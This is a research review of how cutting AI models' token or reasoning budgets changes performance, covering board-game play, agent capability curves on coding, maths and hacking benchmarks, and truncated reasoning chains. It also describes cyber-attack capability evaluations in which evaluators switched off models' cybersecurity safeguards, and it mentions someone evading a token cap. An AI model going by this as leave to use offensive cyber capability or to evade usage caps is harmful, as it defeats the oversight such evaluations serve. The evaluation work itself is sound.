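The token counts also don't carry over from one model to another. GPT-5.4, a larger model, made errors on only 1.9% of moves, using 807 tokens per move. GPT-5 nano used nine times as many tokens and made errors six times as often. A limit of 1,000 tokens per move would barely have affected the stronger model on an average move but would have severely impaired the weaker one.

A large reasoning budget doesn't guarantee competence either. Rada and Lisý had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 each play ten games of Connect Four against a moderately strong search program. All three models had high effort settings and lost every game, after making about ten moves on average.

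Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, studied what models do with their extra tokens. They held a tournament in which 27 models played four-in-a-row, the game van Opheusden and colleagues had used to study human planning. For the 14 models whose full reasoning they could read, they converted each piece of reasoning into a tree of the moves the model considered. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B considered more moves at high effort than at medium and won more of its games. Only the effort setting differed, so unless the improvement was due to chance, the extra reasoning must have caused it.

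But the models did not use that reasoning as an engine would. Their deepest lines averaged between 1.0 and 3.5 plies, compared with the four to six that van Opheusden and colleagues estimated for people. The human figure comes from a model fitted to people's moves, so the two aren't strictly comparable. Models that considered more candidate moves tended to win more, while looking further ahead made no clear difference. For every model, the final choice was easier to predict from the positions one ply ahead than from the whole tree, so the models seemed to ignore the longer lines they had written out.

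Chen and colleagues tested this by deleting parts of the reasoning and having three models choose again. When they removed everything about the move a model had chosen, it switched to a different move in 32% to 60% of cases. When they put back only the parts about that move's immediate consequences, it switched in between 2.5% and 4.5% of cases. Restoring the deeper lines made almost no further difference.

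This suggests that a model could lose much of its reasoning about a board game and still play almost as well, as long as it considered each plausible move once. A limit that stopped it before it reached the best candidate could weaken its play far more. An engine's first pass covers every legal move, but a language model does not necessarily survey all the moves first. The result comes from one game and from openly available models, so it may not hold for tasks where each step depends on the last, such as mathematical derivations.

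### People and models on the same positions

Nobody seems to have tested people and language models on the same positions and measured how their errors change with the time or reasoning budget. Pleiss and colleagues say they have no human baseline and propose one as future work. Liu and colleagues compared their models with Maia, a program that imitates human play, but did not vary Maia's time. Chen and colleagues studied the same game as van Opheusden and colleagues, but their models faced different positions from the human players.

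Kuperwajs and colleagues had human moves at several speeds and Stockfish's choices at two search depths for the same two positions. Zegners and colleagues gave an engine the same positions as professional players but kept its budget fixed, so their data show how errors vary with time for the players but cover only one budget for the engine.

Existing data could be used to fill this gap. Anderson and colleagues' endgame dataset includes the time on the player's clock and an exact list of the blunders for each position. A researcher could give a sample of these positions to a language model at several effort settings, then compare the error rates at each level of blunder potential. If the model's errors rose in the same proportions as people's, harder positions could not explain the resemblance, though the errors might still have different causes.

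## Gradual decline: agent success across token budgets

The best evidence that AI agents lose ability gradually with smaller token budgets comes from tasks that take hours, such as repairing a large program or breaking into a simulated company network. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) produced much of this evidence. It plots the number of tasks an agent has solved against the number of tokens used, and calls the graph a capability curve.

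### Seven benchmarks

McFadyen and colleagues used results from 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026. They ran three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus and three of OpenAI's GPT-5 on five benchmarks. For two cybersecurity benchmarks, they reused AISI's earlier data, which covered ten models on one and five on the other.

Agents need some help to use millions of tokens. Whenever an agent's working text passed 130,000 tokens, the model wrote a summary to replace the older part. The agent could also submit up to 999 answers. In half the runs on the five main benchmarks, it learned how each answer had scored, and the run ended at the first fully correct one. In the other half, it got the same neutral message after every answer and had to decide whether to keep trying. The software also stopped a run once the agent had given essentially the same answer three times in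 a row.

The table shows how much the average score rose when the token budget increased from the largest that published tests usually allow to the cap in this study. The last column shows the average gain per doubling of the budget.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Cap in this study | Gain in points | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 3.5 |
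| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.03 |

McFadyen and colleagues describe both software benchmarks as having little left to gain. On TerminalBench, the gain looks small mostly because the budget grew by only about a third. Its gain per doubling is close to FrontierMath's, and all six models were still improving at the cap. Larger budget cuts would also lower performance on both software benchmarks. AISI's July 2026 summary, *More compute, more capability*, reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on them by about 25%.

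HealthBench is the clear exception. All six models levelled off within 16,000 tokens, so cutting the 10-million-token cap more than 600-fold would have barely lowered their scores. McFadyen and colleagues can't tell whether the questions mostly test knowledge, which more thinking can't add, or whether the grading doesn't give better answers higher scores. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code.

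Feedback matters for a similar reason. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting agents submit further answers added 25 points when they learned whether they were right and 9 when they didn't. Without feedback, more than 90% of runs on every main benchmark except TerminalBench ended because the agent kept repeating an answer. A lower token cap doesn't affect a run that would have stopped before reaching it. On TerminalBench, about a third of the runs without feedback used up their tokens.

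The cybersecurity benchmarks had the largest caps: 50 million tokens for each of 71 hacking challenges, and 100 million for The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. All ten models were still improving at the cap on the challenges, and three of the five were on the network attack. (The bar for "still improving" is low, at one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens.)

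### Why the total can be smooth

On AISI's hacking challenges, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which AISI wrote with the security company Irregular in March 2026, gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is a gain of 25 points over about 4.6 doublings, or roughly 5 points per doubling.

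Conversely, each halving of the token budget lowers the success rate by about 5 percentage points. That is a sixth of the successes when the rate is 30% but half of them when it is 10%, so each halving removes a larger share of the remaining successes. Even so, this decline is more regular than the late one that Anderson and colleagues found in blitz endgames.

An average can fall gradually even if every task fails abruptly, provided the tasks need different budgets. It falls in equal steps if these minimum budgets are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that as many tasks need between 1 and 2 million tokens as need between 10 and 20 million. If the cheapest task needs *b*₁ tokens and the most expensive needs *b*₂, the success rate at any budget *B* between them is

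S(*B*) = log(*B* / *b*₁) / log(*b*₂ / *b*₁)

This is a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the budget. Halving *B* always lowers the success rate by log 2 / log(*b*₂ / *b*₁). If the most demanding task needs a thousand times as many tokens as the least demanding, that is about 10 percentage points.

The curve is smooth mostly because the number of tokens each task needs is spread evenly across the range. If nearly all the tasks needed between 5 and 10 million tokens, the same agent's curve would be almost flat above 10 million and drop steeply just below it. The shape of the curve therefore depends partly on which tasks the evaluators chose, and a company that uses an agent for one kind of job can't count on getting the same curve.

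Real tasks seem to come fairly close to having a sharp minimum token budget. If an agent had the same small chance of finding the solution with every token it used, the budget that gave it a 90% chance of success would be about 22 times the budget that gave it a 10% chance. But Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues found in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* that successful runs at the same task vary little in the logarithm of the tokens they need. They say this distinguishes one long run from many independent attempts, and they model each task's success curve as a narrow S-shape.

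Repeated attempts at the same task also tend to have the same outcome. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of software tasks by METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI agents. In 83% of cases, all of a model's attempts at a task had the same outcome, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the attempts had been independent. Many tasks therefore seem to be either well within a model's abilities or well beyond them, though this alone doesn't show that the token budget made the difference.

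Zhao's main argument is about a different graph, which plots success against task length. Researchers have read such graphs as evidence that an agent becomes less likely to fail the longer it has been working. Suppose instead that at every length, half the tasks carry a 50% risk of failure per hour and half carry a 5% risk, and that these risks never change. Success rates would be 72.5% on one-hour tasks, 57.6% on two-hour tasks and 49.1% on three-hour tasks. The apparent risk falls from 27.5% in the first hour to about 15% in the third because the tasks the agent hasn't yet failed are mostly the safer ones. Zhao proves that many smooth curves of this kind fit a risk that rises, falls or stays constant within each task. Such curves therefore can't show whether agents' errors are concentrated near the end of a task, like those of a chess player in time trouble.

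Smooth totals also emerge from ragged parts in ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026), which gave five models at least 12 hours on each of 134 tasks. The curves for single tasks include long plateaus, sudden breakthroughs and some reversals. Averaged over all the tasks, each model's best score so far followed the curve

S(*t*) = S_max / (1 + (*t*_mid / *t*)^β)

where *t* is the time spent, S_max is the highest score the model would approach, *t*_mid is the time at which it reaches half that score, and β sets the steepness. The curve fitted better as ByteDance's researchers averaged over more tasks. It also fitted better than a straight line on a logarithmic axis, with a typical error of 0.39 points out of 100 against 0.72 (though the straight line has one fewer number to adjust).

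The S-shaped curve follows from the argument about minimum budgets if the minimums cluster around a typical value, and the straight line approximates its middle. When β = 1, halving the time from 16 times *t*_mid to 8 times lowers the score by 5% of the maximum, but halving it from twice *t*_mid to *t*_mid lowers it by 17%. Someone who tested only the first cut would greatly underestimate the effect of the later one. *EdgeBench* measured hours rather than tokens, so its numbers don't translate directly into token caps.

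### The longest tasks go first

The tasks an agent loses first are mostly the ones that would take a person longest. AISI compared human working times with the fewest tokens that any agent had needed, using 78 of its own hacking challenges and 211 of METR's software tasks. The relationship was roughly a power law:

tokens needed ∝ (human time)^*p*, with *p* between about 0.7 and 1.0

A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs 5 to 10 times as many tokens. The data are widely scattered, and the comparison excludes tasks that no agent solved.

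As a rough guide, AISI says an agent needs thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long task. These round numbers grow faster than the formula allows. Even with *p* = 1, an hour-long task needs only 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, which would raise thousands to hundreds of thousands rather than millions.

Mathematics shows a similar pattern. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared GPT-5.4's token use with the times of the five fastest human solvers on a website of mathematical programming problems. Token use grew as human time to the power of 0.64, and human time accounted for a little over half the variation in tokens. The study counted only the tokens the model wrote, while AISI's budgets also include the tokens an agent reads. An agent with a long history reads more at each step,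 which may be one reason AISI's exponents are higher.

Agents use many of these tokens just to carry out the task. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* warns against treating all growth in token use as a sign that models are thinking harder, because they are also taking on larger tasks. This weakens the comparison with chess, where a player in time trouble still makes every move, only faster. An agent that reaches its token cap halfway through a long job is more like a player who runs out of time at move 25, even if every move so far was good.

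In an invented set of ten tasks, each task has a sharp minimum token budget. The first needs 100,000 tokens and takes a person 2 minutes. Each later task needs twice as many tokens as the one before and takes a person twice as long, so the last needs 51.2 million tokens and takes a person about 17 hours.

| Budget (tokens) | Tasks solved | Longest task solved, in human time | Share of all the human working time |
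|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 10 | 17 hours | 100% |
| 30 million | 9 | 8.5 hours | 50% |
| 15 million | 8 | 4.3 hours | 25% |
| 7.5 million | 7 | 2.1 hours | 12% |
| 3.8 million | 6 | 1.1 hours | 6% |
| 1.9 million | 5 | 32 minutes | 3% |

With each halving of the token budget, the agent loses the longest task it could still solve. After five halvings, a 32-fold cut, it still solves five of the ten tasks, but the five it has lost would take a person about 33 of the 34 hours needed for all ten. Whether a decline counts as small can therefore depend on whether one counts tasks or hours.

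The Last Ones is a real example of a task that needs a large token budget. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it, and no model it tested finished the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. A model with a smaller budget could still complete some of the 32 steps, so as the budget shrinks, its average progress would fall more gradually than its chance of finishing.

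AISI summarizes these effects with a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model has an 80% chance of completing. AISI's July estimate for the best current models was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. One recent model's time horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours over the same range.

A 20-fold cut therefore shortened the estimated horizon about sevenfold. If tokens were the only limit, the power law would predict a larger drop, by a factor of 20 for *p* = 1 and about 70 for *p* = 0.7. The drop was probably smaller because models also fail for reasons that more tokens don't fix, which makes the horizon at 50 million tokens shorter than the budget alone would allow.

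The 14-hour figure is also quite uncertain. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from earlier in 2026, the longest task in the suite took 12 hours and only six took eight hours or more. AISI kept the cap at 2.5 million tokens there partly because the newest models succeeded so often without the cap that AISI couldn't calculate a horizon. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt under that cap, and solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed it.

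### Stopping a long run or starting a short one

In all these token curves, the result for a smaller budget is what an agent had achieved partway through a long run. METR (2026) points out that a separate, shorter run would give the same result only if the agent's behavior depends on what has already happened and not on what it expects to happen later.

The inference is fairly safe for an agent that doesn't know its limit, because it has no reason to act differently in its first 5 million tokens under a 5-million-token cap than under a 10-million-token cap. The prompts that McFadyen and colleagues print don't mention a token limit, so their curves describe this case best. METR recommends telling both people and agents their budgets, but says it is unclear how much difference this makes.

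A more immediate problem is that the curves credit an agent with its best answer so far. Counting only the first or last answer lowered scores most on HealthBench, because models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. Stopping earlier might have helped a user who takes the last answer. On SWE-Bench Pro, models kept their correct answers, so the scoring rule made no difference.

The start of a long job also may not be equivalent to a short job. Zhao asked two openly available models to carry out a sequence of steps, then one twice as long. In all four experiments, the models were less accurate on the shared opening steps when the sequence was longer. The longer version also came with longer lists to read, which seems to account for much of the effect. The experiments varied the length of the task rather than the budget, but they are a reason to test short runs directly.

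Anyone who sets a token cap also has to consider that users can retry. McFadyen and colleagues compared one run at the full cap with ten runs at a tenth of the cap, and counted the ten as a success if any run solved the task.

| Benchmark | One run at the full cap | Ten runs at a tenth of the cap |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% |
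| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% |

On average, ten tries more than made up for a tenfold cut in the budget for each try. To benefit, the user has to be able to recognize the right answer among the ten, which is easy when a program passes its tests and hard for most exam questions. Restarting also helped newer models less. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did better on FrontierMath with one long run than with ten short ones. At much smaller total budgets, one long run also beat ten short ones on the mathematics and software benchmarks, because the short runs ended before making much progress.

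### Forecasting from one curve to another

Extending a single curve a short way works well. ByteDance's researchers fitted their S-shaped curve to the first 6.5 hours of each model's average score and predicted the rest of the 12 hours, with a typical error under one point out of 100 for all five models. This supports the gradual view, but going from 6.5 hours to 12 is less than one doubling, and the forecast covered the same models and tasks.

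Forecasting success at a much larger budget from small-budget runs is harder, and AISI lists it as an open question. A task that an agent fails at 1 million tokens may need 2 million or 40 million, or the model may be unable to do it at any budget. In AISI's March tests, agents solved about 8% of the tasks only after using between 10 and 50 million tokens. A test capped at 10 million tokens would have recorded all of those tasks as failures.

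Runs with small token budgets still give some information about a model's ability. Jorgensen and colleagues could distinguish successive generations of models using just 20 runs, each cut off at 1 million tokens. That is at most 20 million tokens in total, while the full evaluation can use nearly 27 billion, with five runs on each of 107 tasks and up to 50 million tokens a run. But telling which of two models is stronger is much easier than predicting how many tasks either will solve with 50 times the budget.

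A regulator can test what an agent can do under a small token cap with little compute, but needs more compute to measure how much more the agent could do if someone evaded the cap.

There is no evidence that a curve from one benchmark applies to another. The same six models gained about a hundred times as much per doubling on FrontierMath as on HealthBench. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because the study used only 12 of its problems and the gain varied widely between models.

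Curves from older models are also a poor basis for predicting newer ones. Comparing generations task by task, McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models improved mainly by solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably. Token savings were less consistent. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while later ones generally kept improving with more tokens. Cutting a 10-million-token budget might therefore barely affect last year's model but remove much of the improvement in this year's. AISI adds that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark, so a newer model isn't certain to do better on any one task.

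It is less clear how much steeper the newer curves are. McFadyen and colleagues found a strong link between a model's release date and its gain per tenfold increase in tokens on the hacking challenges, and a fairly strong one on FrontierMath and TerminalBench. They found little or no link on the other three benchmarks. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that later models reach higher scores and can use larger budgets, but that their gain per token shows no consistent trend. The two findings are compatible if the curves steepen only on certain kinds of task.

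Sometimes an older model's success curve can't show how the next model will perform. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on an attack against a simulated network with stronger defenses than The Last Ones. AISI switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards for the test. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on every attempt, while both GPT-6 models succeeded in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol's success curve would have been flat at zero, and no extrapolation from it could have predicted the GPT-6 results.

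Newer models can complete longer tasks under the same token cap. With 2.5 million tokens per task, AISI estimated an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. By July 2026, its estimate for the best models under that cap was about 2 hours. By then, Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, had solved the suite's six longest tasks, each of which would take a human expert at least eight hours, on every attempt within 2.5 million tokens.

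## Sudden decline: reasoning cut off before the answer

A language model that works through a problem in a single chain of reasoning may have no answer when a token cap stops it, whereas a chess engine always has a move ready.

Su and colleagues cut reasoning chains in this way. With half its usual tokens, DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 17% of the problems, compared with 53% with no reasoning. With a tenth of their usual tokens, DeepSeek-V3.2 and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 solved none. At that limit, Gemini 3 Flash solved 17%, compared with 67% when told to answer without reasoning, while Grok 4.1 still solved 83%.

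### Wrong answers and missing ones

Su and colleagues got these percentages by cutting off reasoning on problems from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. They don't state how many problems they used, but the results all fit 30, the number the contest sets each year. In that case, 53% would be 16 problems and 17% would be 5. A gap that large is unlikely to be chance, although a gap of two or three problems easily could be.

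A bigger difficulty is that Su and colleagues report only the share of right answers, so a model that gives a wrong number scores the same as one that runs out of tokens before answering. In chess, the first would be a blunder and the second a loss on time. Their hypothesis that half-finished reasoning misleads the model applies only if the model answers, and the scores of zero suggest that it often didn't. DeepSeek-V3.2 solved about half of these problems without reasoning, so even when badly misled it should have got a few right.

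A model can run out of tokens one digit before completing a correct answer, as *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (Zeng, Hua and colleagues, 2026) shows. The open model Qwen3-8B had 8,192 tokens to count the whole-number solutions of an equation. It found the right method within a few hundred tokens, then kept rechecking its work. It eventually calculated the correct answer, 51 + 67 − 1 = 117, but reached the limit after writing "answer is 11", and the grading program recorded a failure. A version of the model trained to reason more briefly needed only 1,897 tokens.

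Grok's good results may have a dull explanation. Su and colleagues don't report how many tokens each model used under its limit, so Grok 4.1 may have written more than it was supposed to. When Zeng and colleagues told a version called Grok 4.1 Fast to think for at most 2,048 tokens, it averaged 9,361 on AIME problems. (A model can ignore an instruction more easily than a cap, so this is only a hint.)

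The form of the reasoning also mattered. With 30% of its usual tokens, Gemini 3 Flash solved 43% of the problems when it reasoned by writing a program, and none when it reasoned in ordinary language. Su and colleagues suggest that half a program still contains its logic, which may not be true of half an argument. But a computer also ran the program, so the model didn't have to do the arithmetic itself.

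### Why accuracy falls off a cliff

Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Coupling Tax*, measured finished and unfinished chains separately. They tested Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 grade-school mathematics problems, with a single limit for the reasoning and the answer together. The model's accuracy at a limit of *b* tokens is

A(*b*) = F(*b*) × *a*_done + (1 − F(*b*)) × *a*_cut

where F(*b*) is the share of chains that finish within *b* tokens, *a*_done is the accuracy of those chains, and *a*_cut is the accuracy of the rest.

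At 512 tokens, 37.4% of reasoning chains finished. The model was right on 99.0% of those and 31.8% of the others, so its overall accuracy was 0.374 × 0.990 + 0.626 × 0.318, or 56.9%. If 60% of chains had finished, with the same two accuracies, overall accuracy would have been about 72%. The formula is true by definition, but the figures in it show that nearly all the model's errors came from chains that were cut off.

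The 31.8% reflects lenient grading, since Nie and colleagues graded the last number in any response that contained no clear answer. If they had accepted only explicit final answers, accuracy at 512 tokens would have been below 6%, though partly because that rule would also have rejected most of the finished responses.

They also ran the model with its reasoning mode switched off.

| Token limit | Chains finished | Accuracy with reasoning | Accuracy without reasoning mode |
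|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | about 93% | 93.1% | about 93% |
| 512 | 37.4% | 56.9% | 93.1% |
| 256 | 1.4% | 18.0% | 87.5% |
| 128 | 0% | 3.0% | 50.8% |

With reasoning on, cutting the token limit from 2,048 to 256 lowers accuracy from 93% to 18%. With reasoning off, accuracy barely changes over that range but falls sharply at a slightly lower limit. Answers in this mode average about 150 tokens, far more than a bare number needs, so they must include some short working, which a 128-token limit often cuts off. The dip that the collapse view predicts therefore comes partly from comparing a short way of working with a long one.

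As with the AI Security Institute's hacking challenges, the decline is steeper when the problems need similar numbers of tokens. Suppose a model gets 99% of problems right when it finishes reasoning and 10% when it doesn't. Its reasoning chains average 1,000 tokens on each of two tests, but their lengths are spread evenly between 900 and 1,100 tokens on one test and between 200 and 1,800 on the other.

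| Token limit | Accuracy, chains of 900–1,100 tokens | Accuracy, chains of 200–1,800 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1,100 | 99.0% | 60.1% |
| 1,000 | 54.5% | 54.5% |
| 900 | 10.0% | 48.9% |

Lowering the limit from 1,100 to 900 reduces the score by 89 points on the first test and 11 on the second. In general, the drop equals (*a*_done − *a*_cut) times the share of chains that end between the new limit and the old one. We can therefore predict where the score will fall sharply from the chain lengths alone, without testing any lower limits.

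Harder problems take longer chains of reasoning, so as the budget shrinks, the sudden drop in accuracy comes sooner for them. Nie and colleagues found this on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. With 2,048 tokens, Qwen3-8B solved 81.4% of the easiest level and 21.6% of the hardest. With 512 tokens, it solved 11.6% and 2.2%.

The formula also gives the point at which reasoning becomes worth switching on. If *a*_direct is the accuracy without reasoning mode, the two modes are equal when

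F(*b*) = (*a*_direct − *a*_cut) / (*a*_done − *a*_cut)

On GSM8K this comes to (0.931 − 0.318) / (0.990 − 0.318), or 91%, so more than nine chains in ten have to finish before reasoning improves accuracy. That is why reasoning only matched the accuracy of answering without it at about 2,048 tokens, even though the median chain was 540 tokens long. Even at that budget, reasoning could add little accuracy on problems this easy.

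The pattern also appears outside mathematics. Nie and colleagues gave the model five tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tests. In one, the model must work out who holds which object after a series of swaps. With 256 tokens, it got 0.8% right with reasoning and 88.8% without. With 2,048, it got 99.2% right with reasoning and 94.8% without. Across the five tasks, accuracy with reasoning was 33 percentage points lower than without it at 256 tokens and 11 points higher at 2,048.

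Larger commercial models also decline suddenly when their token budgets are cut. Zeng and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro nominal budgets of about 2,000 and 8,000 tokens. It solved 10% of AIME problems on the smaller budget and 80% on the larger. On MATH-500, where it needed fewer tokens, the larger budget raised its score only from 79.2% to 99.4%.

### Clipping a model or training it to be brief

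Zeng and colleagues compared two ways of getting a model to use about 2,000 tokens. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, the small open model Qwen3-4B averaged 62.4% on four mathematics tests and used about 6,100 tokens per problem. When they lowered the limit to 2,048, its score fell to 31.9%, and 93.3% of its runs hit the limit.

The researchers also trained two versions of the model to reason more briefly, using reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward. The training for both used the model's confidence in each token. Stretches where the model was confident tended to contain the mathematics, and those where it wasn't, hesitation and repeated checking. The training discouraged the low-confidence stretches when a run went on too long. One version averaged 1,886 tokens and scored 61.0%, and the other averaged 2,026 tokens and scored 62.3%.

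The comparison somewhat favors the trained models, because they matched the clipped model only in average length and could still use up to 8,192 tokens on a problem. They averaged 2,253 and 2,532 tokens on AIME, more than the clipped model's limit, and about 1,250 and 1,400 on MATH-500. Like chess players, they used less on easy problems and more on hard ones, while the clipped model used nearly its whole allowance on every problem.

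*Settle* (2026) reports a smaller but substantial gap when models have to answer at the limit. A Qwen3-4B model trained to recognize when it could stop scored 93.7% with an average of 2,356 tokens. The original model scored 80.8% under a limit that brought its average down to 2,314.

Training a model under a token limit can teach it to fit within that limit, even without a special method. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) trained a small model with its responses cut off at 8,192 tokens. Its accuracy fell by only 1.6 points on average across several tests, but by 4.1 points on AIME, where it needs the longest chains of reasoning.

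Models trained to reason at length are the most likely to be cut off before they answer. In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025), Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning fell from 72.2% to 53.5% on basic mathematics when limited to 1,024 tokens. The ordinary Phi-4 scored 78.9% and averaged 379 tokens, so that limit would rarely have cut it off. Su and colleagues suggest that training models to reason at length makes them depend on finishing their chains of reasoning. That may be right, but the length of the chains alone would explain much of the drop.

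Even a generous limit cuts off some extremely long chains of reasoning. In *Autodata* (2026), the small model Qwen3.5-4B ran out of tokens on 23.75% of a set of difficult problems, even with 65,536 tokens for each. After training on problems that AI agents had written, it ran out on about 4%. Some of the apparent improvement in reasoning after such training may come only from finishing more answers.

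### Making the model answer

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget*, avoided missing answers by making the models answer at the limit. They saved the full reasoning of seven models on five multiple-choice tests in medicine, science and other subjects, then cut it at various points and asked for an answer each time.

They also gave the unfinished reasoning to a separate system called Jev, which writes no text. It scores the available options in one pass and picks the best, using a small fraction of the compute. If the model had finished within the limit, they used its answer in both conditions.

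| Token limit | Model forced to answer | Lost since the row above | Jev answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 76.8% | | 77.0% |
| 8,000 | 76.2% | 0.6 points | 76.6% |
| 4,000 | 75.0% | 1.2 points | 76.5% |
| 2,000 | 73.1% | 1.9 points | 76.3% |
| 1,000 | 70.1% | 3.0 points | 75.2% |
| 500 | 65.5% | 4.6 points | 73.9% |
| No reasoning | 53.4% | 12.1 points | 68.0% |

The score does not dip here. It is 12 points higher with 500 tokens of unfinished reasoning than with none, and each halving of the budget lowers it by more than the last in a fairly regular way. This is the best evidence against the collapse view as a general account of language models. But it comes from multiple-choice questions, where any answer has a chance of being right and a model can lean towards an option long before it has proved anything. Neither advantage applies to a contest problem whose answer could be any number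 up to 999.

Results on individual tests also differed widely from the averages. At 1,500 tokens, forced answers scored only 1 point below the full-length result on MedQA, a medical test, but 15 points below it on GPQA-Diamond, which asks graduate-level science questions.

Jev's lead at 1,500 tokens was 4.1 points overall (75.8% against 71.7%) and 8.6 points on questions where the limit had interrupted the reasoning. The forced models usually had all their reasoning to work from, while Jev had only about the last 1,000 tokens, but the gap was nearly as large when Wang and colleagues gave both the same 1,000 tokens. Interrupted models evidently don't always make the best use of their own reasoning. But Jev was nearly 15 points ahead before it was given any reasoning, so much of its lead may come from questions it could answer without it.

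Comparing Jev's answers before and after it reads a chain of reasoning gives a better idea of how useful unfinished reasoning is. After reading the first tenth of a chain, Jev changed 6.2% of its answers from wrong to right and 3.7% from right to wrong. After the whole chain, the figures were 14.4% and 5.2%. Partial reasoning does sometimes mislead a reader, as Su and colleagues proposed, but on these tests it helps more often.

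Nie and colleagues also found unfinished reasoning useful in mathematics. They took 106 MATH-500 problems on which Qwen3-8B had run out of tokens even with reasoning mode off, and let it reason for 1,024 tokens. None of the chains finished, and 10.4% were correct when graded as they stood. When the same model read the unfinished chains with reasoning mode off and had another 256 tokens to answer, it got 35.8% right. Some of that gain could come from the extra working in those 256 tokens. On the full test, this method was slightly worse than skipping the reasoning when the chains stopped at 2,048 tokens (67.2% against 68.4%), and about 5 points better when they stopped at 4,096.

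### When more reasoning loses the answer

Stopping early can also help, because models often keep reasoning after they find the right answer. In *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) looked for the step where the correct answer first appeared in responses to MATH-500 problems. All three models they tested continued well past that step in more than half of the samples. In one example, the model had the answer after 500 tokens and wrote another 452.

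Huang and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a model's longer responses were more likely to be wrong on 72% of the AIME problems it solved only some of the time. The extra length didn't necessarily cause the errors, because a run that has gone wrong tends to continue for longer, just as a confused chess player takes more time over a bad move.

Stopping the same run at different points avoids this bias. In *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) replayed saved reasoning from five models on eight tests and applied ten methods for deciding when to stop. Whenever one method stopped at a right answer, they counted how often methods that stopped later in the same run gave a wrong one.

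For one model, R1-Qwen3-8B, this happened less than 2% of the time on three mathematics tests, but 17.9% of the time on programming problems and 20.6% on a test of whether the model can recognize false statements. In one run, another model, gpt-oss-20b, judged two options correct, then thought of a possible exception involving trade secrets and dropped one of the options. It gave the wrong answer at every later stopping point.

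Models' answers are somewhat random, so some reversals would happen by chance. To allow for this, Nguyen and colleagues picked stopping points at random and generated eight answers at each. Average accuracy rose with more reasoning, but within single runs it sometimes fell, and did so more than chance predicted. The excess was small, averaging about 1.2 percentage points. In a sample they read closely, the model's written conclusion stayed the same in about 40% of the reversals. Part of the instability may therefore come from how a model responds to the interruption rather than from the reasoning before it.

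Some models keep reasoning after their reasoning is cut off. Qwen3.5-4B did so in its final answer in nearly half of the earliest stops, whereas gpt-oss-20b almost never did. Qwen3.5-4B's score also dipped on factual questions. It scored 52.4% with no reasoning and 56.9% with full reasoning, but only about 46% under two of the better stopping methods. The dip is therefore not limited to mathematics or to ungraded, half-written answers, though gpt-oss-20b had no dip on the same questions.

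In principle, stopping at the right point could save many tokens. Nguyen and colleagues calculated how gpt-oss-20b would score on mathematics and science if someone who knew the answers picked the smallest of 12 budgets that gave a correct one for each question. It would have scored 89.4%, compared with 82.4% with full reasoning, and used fewer tokens. The real room for improvement is smaller, because a lucky guess at any of the 12 budgets could count as correct. None of the ten methods came close to the result of choosing budgets this way. Their most common failure was stopping too early.

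### What an evaluator could forecast

In tests by Nie and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues, every cut to the reasoning budget lowered average accuracy when the model kept working in the same way, although single runs sometimes improved. But accuracy can rise if the smallest budget means switching reasoning off. Qwen3-8B would go from 57% to 93% on GSM8K if its operator replaced 512 tokens of reasoning with a direct answer of about 150 tokens.

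Performance declines suddenly when problems are of similar length and unfinished work earns no credit, whereas the decline was gradual when systems were forced to answer varied multiple-choice questions.

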